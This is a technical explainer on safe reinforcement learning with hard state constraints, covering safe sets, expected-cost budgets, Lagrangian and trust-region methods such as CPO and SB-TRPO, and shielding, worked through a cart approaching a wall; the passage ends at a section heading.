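# Hard state constraints in reinforcement learning: how learned policies are kept within safe states

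## What makes a safety constraint on state "hard"?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The basic method does not prevent unsafe behavior. For example, a self-driving car rewarded for speed may learn to drive fast and collide more often (Zhao, He et al., 2023, *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*). Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the agent may do. The strictest kind is a hard state constraint, which requires the agent to stay within a set of allowed states at every time step, with no violations permitted. The idea comes from control theory, an older engineering discipline that deals with steering machines whose equations of motion are known. Most of the difficulty is in applying it to agents that must learn those equations from data or do without them.

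### The constraint written out

The state s is a description of the situation, complete enough to predict what follows. In each state the agent chooses an action a, and the dynamics, here a function f, give the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

If transitions are random, a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state s′ replaces f. Each step also yields a reward r, a single number. These pieces, together with a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The agent learns by searching for the policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where later rewards count for less.

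A hard state constraint leaves this objective alone and shrinks the set of policies that may compete for it. If C is the set of allowed states, a policy qualifies only when

sₜ ∈ C for every t = 0, 1, 2, …

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, write the same requirement as h(sₜ) ≤ 0, where the function h is positive exactly in the forbidden states. The constraint must hold at every step, so any number of safe steps cannot make up for an unsafe one. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface. One release in the wrong place breaks the glass, however safely the robot behaves on average.

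The literature also uses "constraint" for weaker requirements, including some that concern states. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations. The one called "state constraint" limits the expected, discounted number of visits to unsafe states, so with any threshold above zero the agent may still enter them occasionally. The formulation closest to a hard constraint requires a safety cost to stay under its threshold at each step with probability one.

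### Staying bounded and settling down

In many applications, C is a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate of the state, or a ball of fixed radius around some point. A policy that meets such a constraint produces bounded trajectories, meaning that the state never goes beyond these limits. A drone that has to stay inside a netted flying area has this kind of constraint.

Boundedness is a weaker property than convergence, which requires the state to approach a target and remain there. Control theorists often prove convergence by finding a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021, *Safe Learning in Robotics*). A box constraint doesn't require this decrease, so a drone that circles forever inside its net satisfies the constraint without converging. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive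 Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats constraint satisfaction and stability separately. It starts with a controller add-on that enforces constraints, then adds stability guarantees ranging from bounded convergence to the more demanding uniform asymptotic stability.

A state can converge without satisfying its constraint. A converging state stays within some bound, but perhaps not within the prescribed one. For example, a vehicle that drives through a barrier and then returns to its parking space has converged, even though it violated the constraint on the way.

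### A cart in front of a wall

A cart moves along a straight track towards a wall. Its state is a position p, in metres, and a speed v, in metres per second. The wall stands at p = 10. The action is the acceleration a, anywhere between −2 and +2 m/s², and the dynamics are dp/dt = v and dv/dt = a, which engineers call a double integrator. The constraint is p ≤ 10. (A cart that comes to rest exactly at 10 m counts as having stopped in time.)

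Suppose the cart moves towards the wall at speed v and brakes as hard as it can. It loses 2 m/s every second, so it stops after v/2 seconds. Its average speed during that time is also v/2. The stopping distance is the product:

(v/2) × (v/2) = v²/4

That is 1 m at 2 m/s, 4 m at 4 m/s and 9 m at 6 m/s.

If the cart is at p = 7 with v = 4, it has 3 m of free track but needs 4 m to stop. With the brakes fully on, it reaches the wall one second later at 2 m/s, and gentler braking makes the impact faster. The constraint holds at this instant, but no available action can prevent a violation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which would have to decelerate at roughly 170 times gravity to stop in time.

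This gap between "has not failed" and "can still avoid failing" runs through the whole subject, and three terms describe it.

The failure set contains the states that themselves violate the constraint. For the cart it is p > 10.

The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and all the states from which the system can no longer avoid failure. For the cart moving towards the wall, the tube consists of the states with p + v²/4 > 10. A cart that stands still or moves away is in the tube only if it is already past the wall.

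A control-invariant set is a set of states from each of which some permitted action keeps the system inside the set. If it also excludes all failures, it is a safe set. The states with p + v²/4 ≤ 10, together with the states at or before the wall in which the cart stands still or moves away, form a safe set because full braking never takes the cart out of it. The allowed set p ≤ 10 is not control-invariant. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) shows this with the same kind of system. If the system reaches the position limit with any forward speed, a limited input cannot stop it from crossing. Adding the minimum stopping distance to the position in the constraint fixes this.

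Safe sets differ in size, and the largest is the most useful. The set of all states in which the cart stands still somewhere before the wall is also control-invariant, but a method that kept the cart there would keep it safe only by never letting it move. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, define the largest safe set as the states from which some control policy avoids failure for all time against the worst possible disturbance, and the backward reachable tube as all other states. A method is conservative to the extent that it forbids safe states or actions unnecessarily.

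If a gust could push the cart forward with up to 0.5 m/s², only 1.5 m/s² of braking would be certain, and the stopping distance at 4 m/s would grow from 4 m to about 5.3 m. Worn brakes that managed only 1 m/s² would double the original distance to 8 m. In both cases the failure set stays the same because it depends only on the task, but the tube grows because it also depends on the dynamics. Derajić (2026) concludes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a robot cannot rely on checking its distance to obstacles, because whether a safe continuation exists also depends on its speed and orientation, the limits of its actuators, how far it senses and how the obstacles move.

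A hard constraint can hold only from some starting states, a restriction that *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds into its definition of safety. Starting inside a safe set guarantees that a safe action exists, but the policy may not choose it. Hobbs and colleagues mark this distinction by calling a set forward invariant when the system stays inside it under one particular controller. For example, a learned policy that brakes at half strength may hit the wall from states where full braking would have stopped the car in time.

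### The same cart on a grid

Some methods need finitely many states, and others are easier to follow by hand with whole numbers. For these, we use the grid cart, which has a whole-number distance d to the wall and a speed v of 0, 1, 2 or 3. In each step, the agent changes v by −1, 0 or +1, within those limits, and d then decreases by the new speed. The cart fails if d becomes negative.

At each step the cart first slows by 1 and then moves at its new speed, so a cart braking from speed 3 covers 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 cells before it stops. A cart braking from speed v covers v(v − 1)/2 cells, so the largest safe set consists of the states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

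| Speed | Cells covered while braking | Distances from which a crash is unavoidable, though it has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0, 1, 2 |

If the cart is at distance 3 with speed 2 and speeds up, it arrives at distance 0 with speed 3. That step breaks no rule, because the distance isn't negative, but the cart will crash on the next step whatever the agent does. If it holds its speed instead, it arrives at distance 1 with speed 2 and can still stop. A check on the next state alone would allow both actions, so it would detect the problem too late to prevent the crash. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the basic problem of safety-critical control is that an action that appears to violate nothing can lead to states from which disaster is certain.

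### Three levels of safety

Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance that a method can provide about such a constraint, stated for a constraint function c that should not exceed zero. For the continuous cart, c is p − 10.

At level I, the method encourages the policy to satisfy the constraint. The designer either allows c ≤ ε for some non-negative slack ε and penalizes the slack, or limits the expected total of c over a trajectory. At level II, the constraint holds with at least a stated probability, such as Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ 0.99. At level III, c ≤ 0 is guaranteed to hold at every step, and only this level counts as a hard constraint. One system can have constraints at different levels. The cart's acceleration limit is hard in any case because the motor cannot exceed it.

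The Level II formula in Brunke and colleagues applies to each time step separately. If the cart is safe with probability 0.99 in each of 100 steps, and the steps are independent, the chance that it stays safe throughout is about 37 per cent. To keep the risk over the whole run to 1 per cent without assuming independence, a designer can limit the risk at each step to 0.01 per cent. Wachi and colleagues list a limit on the probability of any violation during a run as a separate formulation and call it hard to solve directly.

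Level II becomes level III when the probability is set to one. In practice, the designer usually has to bound everything that might go wrong. If random pushes on the cart follow a bell curve, a push too strong for the brakes has some small probability at every step, so no policy can rule out a crash. Yang and colleagues therefore drop probabilities and work with the set of all next states that might occur, however unlikely. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that probabilistic methods are the ones that apply where nobody can bound measurement errors, modelling errors and disturbances.

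### Safety in training and safety in use

It also matters when a guarantee starts to hold. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods whose final policy respects the constraint from methods in which every intermediate policy does too. The first kind typically uses penalties to guide learning and lets the agent make mistakes early on. The second kind restricts exploration from the first step, so it tends to be more conservative. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for hard guarantees that hold both during and after training.

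Whether safety matters during training depends on where the training happens. In a simulator, a crash does no damage, however often it happens. Yang and colleagues point out that a perfect simulator is rarely available for robots and cars, so an agent may have to do some or all of its learning on the real machine. Its early mistakes can then cause real damage.

No method can guarantee safety during that kind of training from scratch. Suppose the grid cart is at distance 3 and speed 3, and the agent has three unlabelled buttons for slowing down, holding speed and speeding up. Only slowing down avoids the crash. Before the first press, the agent has no data about which button does what, so more computing power would not help. Any fixed choice leads to a crash under four of the six possible wirings, and a random choice does so two times in three.

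Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, discuss the general form of this obstacle as the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which an agent must guess which of two untried actions has unbounded reward and which has unbounded harm. They also prove a version for an agent that may abstain without penalty. Suppose that over T rounds every situation it meets lies at distance T from the one situation where acting is known to be good. Two reward functions then fit everything the agent knows: one where acting always earns reward, and one where it does harm in proportion to the distance. Whether or not the agent ever acts, its expected loss, averaged over the two cases, grows in proportion to T. The cart is worse off than this agent because at speed 3 it has no harmless way to abstain.

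An engineer can safely let the agent try the buttons by starting the cart at rest, far from the wall, but this still requires prior knowledge. The engineer must know that one press from rest cannot carry the cart into the wall, and the agent must be justified in assuming that the buttons do the same thing near the wall as they did far away. Yang and colleagues show that some form of the second assumption is unavoidable. An agent that explores safely collects data only inside the region it already knows to be safe. To enlarge that region, it must rule out dangerous outcomes beyond the edge, and it can do that with data from inside only if the dynamics have some continuity. Yang and colleagues assume Lipschitz continuity, which means that the next state changes at no more than a fixed rate as the state and action change.

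The prior knowledge often takes the form of a rough model. If the agent knows only that the continuous cart's brakes deliver between 1 and 2 m/s², it has to plan for 1, and at 4 m/s it must stay at or below p = 2. The true limit is p = 6, so the agent gives up four safe metres that it could use if it knew the brakes better. A rough model must still cover all safety-relevant behaviour of the real system. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model conformant and state that provably safe methods do not apply without one. In *Learn With Imagination*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) train with a model they can query but not inspect, though their analysis still assumes that it matches the real system exactly.

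A known safe policy can stand in for some of this. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) states that an agent with no information about the system cannot ensure zero violations with high probability, and so assumes a safe baseline policy. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) also assume a safe policy, a cautious one from a simulator or earlier data, and the agent switches to it when its estimate of future cost gets too high. They prove that their constraint holds with high probability in every training episode. However, the constraint limits only expected total cost, so the result stays below level III even with the safe policy. Their proof also needs a well-calibrated model of the dynamics, which the agent uses to decide when to switch.

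A human supervisor is another source of knowledge. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent ask a mentor what to do, and they assume that advice for one situation carries over to similar ones. They prove that, in general, an agent in this setting either keeps asking at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can become self-sufficient if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that would be learnable if there were no danger.

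Designers without a model, a safe policy or a supervisor can still aim for safety in use if they give up the guarantee of safety during training. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) analyses this trade-off. Its algorithm identifies the unsafe combinations of state and action in a finite expected number of steps, but the agent needs a limited amount of exposure to unsafe events to learn them.

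## Why is a limit on expected cost not a hard constraint?

Much of safe reinforcement learning attaches a cost to unwanted events and limits the cost that the agent incurs on average. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It adds two things to a Markov decision process: a cost C for each step and a budget d. The expected discounted cost of a policy π is

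J_C(π) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …]

and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward J(π) among those with J_C(π) ≤ d. The designer usually supplies the cost function, although some methods infer it from demonstrations. For finitely many states and known transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. The unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state, and both reward and cost are weighted sums of those frequencies.

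If a crash of the cart costs 1 and ends the run, the expected cost of a run without discounting is the probability of a crash. A limit of 0.01 therefore allows one crash in 100 runs. A fleet of 1,000 carts that each make ten runs a day could have 100 crashes a day and stay within the limit. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 adds only about 0.37 to the run's discounted cost, so the cart could crash at that step in 2.7 per cent of runs.

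The budget also applies to the average over starting states, so a policy can concentrate its crashes in a few starting states. If one run in 100 starts close to the wall, the cart may crash in all of those runs as long as it is safe in the rest. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, observed this pattern with a simulated double pendulum. Policies trained under an expected-cost limit prioritized reward from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but many individual runs exceeded it.

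Trained policies also tend to incur as much cost as the budget allows. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, trained a simulated swimming robot to move forward under a speed limit. With one standard method, 99 per cent of episodes were free of violations when the budget was 0, but only 0.1 per cent were when it was 15 units of cost.

### A budget of zero

Setting the budget d to 0 is equivalent to requiring no violations with probability one, provided that costs are never negative and are positive exactly when the state violates the constraint.

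To see why, let Z be the discounted total cost of a single run, so that J_C(π) is the expected value of Z. No term in Z is negative and every discount weight is positive, so Z is zero exactly when the run contains no violation. If violations had a positive probability, Z would exceed some ε > 0 with some probability p > 0, and its expected value would be at least pε. So if the expected value is zero, violations have probability zero. Conversely, if violations have probability zero, then Z is zero with probability one, and its expected value is zero.

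The proof requires non-negative costs, because negative costs on safe steps could offset the cost of a crash. Under this condition, the hard-constrained problem is the limit of the CMDP as the budget shrinks to zero, and Wagner and colleagues use this to apply existing CMDP methods to it.

The limiting case is harder to solve than the others. The usual way to handle a budget is to turn it into a penalty, through the Lagrangian:

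L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets how much L falls for each unit of expected cost. Training looks for the policy that maximizes L and the multiplier that minimizes it. If a policy's expected cost exceeds d, raising λ lowers L without limit, so that policy cannot be the solution. The standard guarantee that some finite λ is enough relies on Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy with J_C(π) < d. At d = 0, no policy meets this condition because expected cost is never negative.

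Suppose the cart should stop as close to the wall as possible, and it earns one unit of reward for each metre its target lies beyond p = 9. It overshoots the target by a random distance of up to 1 m, with a probability density that falls linearly from 2 at zero overshoot to 0 at 1 m. A cart that aims at 9 m never crashes, but one that aims x metres further crashes when the overshoot exceeds 1 − x, which has probability q = x². Allowing a crash probability of q therefore adds √q to the reward.

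With a penalty λ for a crash, the cart maximizes √q − λq. The derivative, 1/(2√q) − λ, is zero at

q = 1/(4λ²)

At λ = 5 the cart aims at 9.1 m and crashes in 1 per cent of runs. At λ = 50 it aims at 9.01 m and crashes in 0.01 per cent. No finite penalty brings the crash probability q to zero, because the slope of √q is infinite at q = 0, so a small enough risk always adds more reward than the penalty removes.

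In some problems, a large enough finite penalty does keep the policy safe. If all overshoots up to 1 m were equally likely, the crash probability would be x, and any penalty above 1 would make the cart aim at exactly 9 m. Some finite penalty also suffices whenever there are finitely many states and actions and a safe policy exists, because the problem is then a linear program. But the designer rarely knows in advance how large the penalty has to be.

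Too large a penalty can also prevent a policy from learning its task. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot ignored the boundary and incurred very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

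### Lagrangian training and CPO

Lagrangian training adjusts the penalty automatically. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ by

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

where α is a learning rate. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

Only the final policy is supposed to meet the budget. In the circle task, Achiam and colleagues saw the cost spike at around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and λ was too low for its new speed. Starting with λ = 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but substantially reduced its reward. With a zero budget, J_C(π) − 0 is never negative, so λ can never come back down if it gets too high. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result then depends heavily on λ's starting value. If λ starts too low, the policy stays unsafe for a long time.

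Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, aims to keep every policy during training close to the budget. It changes the policy πₖ in small steps, and each step solves a local problem:

- maximize the average of A(s, a)
- subject to J_C(πₖ) + (average of A_C(s, a))/(1 − γ) ≤ d
- and an average KL divergence from πₖ of at most δ.

The advantage A(s, a) is the extra reward expected from taking action a in state s instead of following πₖ there, and A_C is the same quantity for cost. The KL divergence measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old policy's. Limiting it to δ defines a "trust region" where data from the old policy still give reasonably good estimates of the new policy's reward and cost. If no policy in this region appears to meet the budget, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost and ignores reward.

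Achiam and colleagues prove that after such an update

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The excess can be large. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, both common settings, it is about 1,400 times ε. The bound also assumes an exact solution, whereas the practical algorithm linearizes the problem and estimates everything from samples. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* notes that these errors force CPO to take additional recovery steps (*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, 2020), which do not always work well.

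In experiments, CPO did much better than its bound, keeping costs near the limit on simulated robots with up to 102 state variables. In the two simplest tasks, the cost settled almost exactly at the limit. This is the right behavior for a budget, but it means a policy trained with CPO will normally use any violations the designer allows.

### Where a budget is the right tool

Many costs are cumulative. Wagner and colleagues mention a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs down, and wear on a machine also builds up over time. No single step violates such a limit, and forbidding any battery use or wear would make the task impossible.

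CMDP methods also need no model of the dynamics. The agent only has to observe its costs, as it does its rewards, so the methods work for robots whose equations of motion nobody has written down. They can still be used when absolute safety is impossible, as with the cart under bell-curve pushes. The zero-budget problem then has no solution, but a CMDP with a small positive budget can still have one, and the designer uses the budget to set explicitly how much risk to accept.

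For a hard constraint, any positive budget is a compromise. Wagner and colleagues object that using one confuses the specification with a setting of the algorithm. In their experiments, the amount of violation that learning required ranged from well below 1 on easy tasks to about 17 on the hardest, and was unrelated to how much harm was acceptable.

### Limiting the cost of every run

Applying the cost limit to each run separately makes a CMDP stricter. In this formulation, which Wachi and colleagues include in their survey, each run's total cost must stay under the limit with probability one.

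An ordinary policy is poorly equipped for this because the state does not show how much of the budget is left. A robot that may spend 30 units should behave differently after spending 29 than at the start. Sootla and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d, and after a step with cost l it becomes

z′ = (z − l)/γ_c

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. (Dividing by γ_c rescales the remaining budget so that the same rule applies at every step.) Once z is negative, the agent receives a fixed penalty n at each step instead of its normal reward. These changes affect only the environment, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it.

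Sootla and colleagues prove that if n is infinite, an optimal policy whose expected penalty is finite stays within the budget with probability one. Computers need a finite n, so in practice the result holds only in the limit as n grows. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went far over budget, but raising it to 10,000 and 100,000 increased the number again. Sootla and colleagues attribute this increase to numerical problems.

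At moderate values of n, the method worked well. On a pendulum swing-up task with a budget of 30, all test runs stayed within the budget for each of three underlying algorithms, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions had runs that exceeded it. On more complex navigation tasks, a few of the method's runs still went over. Each test used 100 runs, which cannot establish that a policy stays within the budget with probability one. A policy that exceeded the budget in 3 per cent of runs would still complete 100 runs without exceeding it about one time in 20.

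For the hard constraint, where d = 0, the extra state variable z adds little. It stays at zero until the first violation and is negative from then on, so it only records whether the cart has crashed. The method becomes a penalty on crashing, with n serving as the λ of the toy example. Sootla and colleagues also leave violations during training unsolved. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), reduces them by adjusting the initial budget as training proceeds.

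### Limiting the cost of every step

A second group of methods limits the cost of the worst step in a run instead of the total cost. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) does this by rewriting the maximum as a sum. The agent tracks the highest cost so far, and each step adds only the amount by which its cost exceeds that record. If the costs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, the increments are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, and their sum is the maximum, 0.7. The method can reuse the mathematics of CPO, although its bounds hold only for runs of finite length.

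This helps with graded costs, such as how far a robot intrudes into a forbidden zone, because many small costs no longer add up to one large cost. But the method limits only the expected value of the maximum cost. If a crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the maximum is 1 in runs with a crash and 0 in the others, so its expected value is again the crash probability.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, respond by also limiting how much the maximum varies between runs. Their constraint is

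(mean of the maximum) + k × (variance of the maximum) ≤ w

for a threshold w. The maximum then stays below w with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy has. With ψ = 1, for example, k = 10 gives about 99 per cent. A larger k raises this figure but never takes it to 100, so the guarantee belongs to level II. Zhao and colleagues accept this and call hard guarantees at every step intractable for an agent without a model.

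Other researchers keep the Lagrangian but let the penalty depend on the state. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that using one multiplier for all states makes policies too cautious in safe regions and not cautious enough near hazards. They require F(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s, where F(s) is the discounted number of future violations from s, and train a neural network to output a multiplier λ(s) for each state.

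Earlier networks of this kind made training unstable. The multipliers lag behind changes in the policy, so they are first too low and then too high, and the network spreads each error to neighboring states. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty on F(s)², with weight ρ, which responds to violations immediately. They also compute a target for each multiplier, max(λ(s) + ρF(s), 0), and train the network to match it instead of adjusting its weights directly by gradient ascent.

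On eight simulated tasks, training was steadier than with the earlier network, and the policies balanced reward and cost best overall among the methods tested. The learned multipliers also made physical sense. In a navigation task, the area of high multipliers around each obstacle grew with the robot's speed because a faster robot needs more distance to brake. The cart's backward reachable tube grows with speed for the same reason.

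Zhang and colleagues prove convergence to an optimal safe policy, but they assume that the network can represent the multipliers exactly, that reward is a concave function of the policy, and that risk is a convex one. Neural network training does not generally satisfy these assumptions. In their experiments, they also relax the constraint to F(s) ≤ 0.1 to avoid excessive caution. At γ = 0.99, a one-step violation that is certain to occur 230 steps ahead passes this test. Some tolerance is hard to avoid because F is never negative, so with a limit of zero the multipliers could only rise, as in ordinary Lagrangian training.

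The cost signal also fades as the policy improves. Once crashes are rare, most batches of training data contain none, and the agent learns little about how to prevent the remaining ones. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, address this with a risk score that is higher when a violation is larger or sooner. In the simplest version, the score is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. For deterministic dynamics and policies, they prove that the exact score is zero only in states from which the policy never violates the constraint.

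When the direction that improves reward conflicts with the one that reduces risk, Hao and colleagues' method removes the opposing part of each before combining them. On an emergency-braking task much like the cart's, the policy was safe from all tested states and came within 1.05 per cent of the optimal result on average. However, the implementation uses a smoothed score that is slightly positive even in safe states, so they have to set the boundary of the safe region at a small positive value.

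### Reducing cost without giving up reward

Wagner and colleagues designed Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) to correct a flaw in CPO that appears when the cost budget is zero. CPO's policy chooses actions at random, so it usually keeps a small probability of an unsafe action and its expected cost stays above zero. CPO can then remain stuck in recovery steps that ignore reward.

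They illustrate this with an agent that must pass through a risky state, where one action is safe and the other is not, to earn its reward. The best policy enters the state and picks the safe action. CPO's recovery step cuts cost as fast as it can, so it never makes entering more likely while the unsafe action has any probability, because that would raise the risk. The agent can end up avoiding the risky state altogether because it has not yet learned to pick the safe action reliably.

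SB-TRPO demands only part of the possible cost reduction at each update. Let c* be the lowest expected cost that any policy in the trust region achieves. The new policy must satisfy

J_C(π) ≤ J_C(πₖ) − β(J_C(πₖ) − c*)

and among the policies that do, the algorithm picks the one with the highest reward. If the current cost is 8, the lowest reachable cost is 4 and β is 0.75, the new cost may be at most 5. Setting β = 1 gives CPO's behavior. A smaller β leaves some freedom to pursue reward while cost falls.

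The practical algorithm averages the step that most improves reward with the step that most reduces cost, giving the cost step just enough weight to reach the required reduction. For finitely many states, Wagner and colleagues prove that the ideal version with β below 1 converges to the lowest possible cost and to the highest reward available at that cost. If a safe policy exists, the cost therefore approaches zero, but the theorem does not guarantee that any policy along the way has a cost of exactly zero. The guarantee for the practical version is weaker and covers small steps with exact gradients.

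The experiments used seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. In the Circle, Push and Goal tasks, a wheeled or point-shaped robot circles inside a boundary, pushes a box to a target or drives to a target among hazards. In the Velocity tasks, a hopping or swimming robot must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. Wagner and colleagues trained each method for 20 million steps with five random seeds. They set β to 0.75 throughout and gave all ten competing methods a budget of zero.

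The table shows four of the methods. The first number in each cell is the average reward, with unsafe episodes counted as zero, and the second is the share of episodes with at least one violation. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5; 1% | 0.96; 1% | 11; 19% | 7.5; 14% |
| Point Push | 0.33; 21% | −1.2; 23% | −0.49; 22% | −0.29; 41% |
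| Car Push | 0.38; 29% | −1.3; 7% | −0.19; 11% | −0.13; 35% |
| Point Goal | 1.6; 32% | −1.3; 14% | 0.09; 21% | 1.3; 53% |
| Car Goal | 1.4; 34% | −0.73; 18% | 0.23; 25% | 1.2; 55% |
| Hopper Velocity | 860; 0% | 880; 0% | 72; 40% | 510; 42% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48; 2% | −3.8; 1% | 1.3; 67% | 18; 43% |

SB-TRPO earned positive reward on all seven tasks. CPO was safer on three of the four Push and Goal tasks, but its reward was negative on five of the seven tasks overall, which can happen when a robot moves away from its goal. In recordings, CPO's car drives back and forth near the middle of the circle and, in the Goal task, stays away from the area with the hazards and the target. We would expect this kind of avoidance from the example of the risky state.

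The results also show that SB-TRPO is far from enforcing a hard constraint. It violated the constraint in 21 to 34 per cent of episodes on the Push and Goal tasks. The 0 per cent for the hopping robot is rounded, since the average cost was slightly above zero. Changing β between 0.6 and 0.9 mostly traded reward for safety at a nearly constant rate. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to noisy gradient estimates and to the sparse cost signal, because in several tasks the robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard. They assume that training takes place in simulation and recommend combining the trained policy with safeguards during use. A shield, which blocks unsafe actions, can serve as such a safeguard.

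## How does a shield block unsafe actions?

A shield checks each action against a formal model before the action takes effect, and blocks it if the model shows that it could lead to a violation. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought this idea into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. The shield is computed before learning starts and needs no access to the learning algorithm's internals, so the same shield works with a lookup table or a neural network, even if the agent has learned nothing yet.

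### Winning a game against the environment

The designer supplies an abstract model and a safety specification, which is a rule whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. Alshiekh and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic, where G means "always", so the grid cart's rule is G(d ≥ 0). Rules can also involve timing. In the paper's main example, a controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. A program translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine that tracks the history the rule depends on, such as how long ago the valve last switched.

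The abstract model describes what the environment might do. For the tank, it puts the inflow between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open and the outflow between 0 and 1. It leaves out how much energy the heater uses, which the agent has to learn. The model can be crude, but it must cover everything the real system can do.

Together, the automaton and the model define a safety game. The environment makes any move that the model allows, the system replies with an action, and the system loses if the rule is ever broken. The winning region W contains the states from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. W is therefore the largest safe set according to the model. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in W.

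The tank's game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a limit the designer did not have to work out. From 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second, with no outflow, would take the tank to 100.

Every state in W has at least one allowed action, and every possible outcome of an allowed action is also in W, so a run that starts in W never leaves it. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, that action could lead to a violation however carefully the agent behaved afterwards.

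Both results depend on the model. If the real system ever does something the model rules out, the game counts this as a win for the system, so the shield guarantees nothing from then on.

### Computing the winning region for the grid cart

To find W, the algorithm starts with all non-failure states. It then removes every state that has no action guaranteed to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this until a pass removes nothing.

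For the grid cart, the current state and action fully determine the next state, and slowing down is always the safest action. A cart at distance d and speed v that slows down arrives at distance d − (v − 1).

1. The first pass removes the states with d < v − 1, where even slowing down leads straight into the wall. These are distance 0 at speed 2, and distances 0 and 1 at speed 3.
2. The second pass removes distance 2 at speed 3. Slowing down from there leads to distance 0 at speed 2, which the first pass removed.
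3. The third pass removes nothing. The tightest remaining case at speed 3 is distance 3, and slowing down from there leads to distance 1 at speed 2, which is still in the set.

The remaining states are those with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. We found the same set earlier by adding up braking distances, but the algorithm computed it using only the rules of movement.

At speed 2 and distance 1, the shield allows one action. Slowing down takes the cart to distance 0 at speed 1, which is in W, whereas holding speed takes it to distance −1 and speeding up to −2. Further from the wall, the agent has more freedom:

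| Distance at speed 2 | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | slow down |
| 3, 4 or 5 | slow down, hold speed |
| 6 or more | all three |

If the cart is at distance 2 from the wall and holds its speed of 2, it will reach the wall without crashing but will be moving too fast to stop there. The shield blocks this action one step before a crash becomes unavoidable.

Now suppose the wheels can slip, so that a moving cart may travel one cell further than its speed. The algorithm has to assume the worst outcome at each step, so the smallest safe distance rises from 1 to 2 at speed 2, and from 3 to 5 at speed 3. These distances don't depend on how often the wheels slip.

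The computation is fast for small models but slows quickly as variables are added. Six variables with 100 values each give 10¹² states. Designers therefore leave everything that doesn't affect safety out of the model.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

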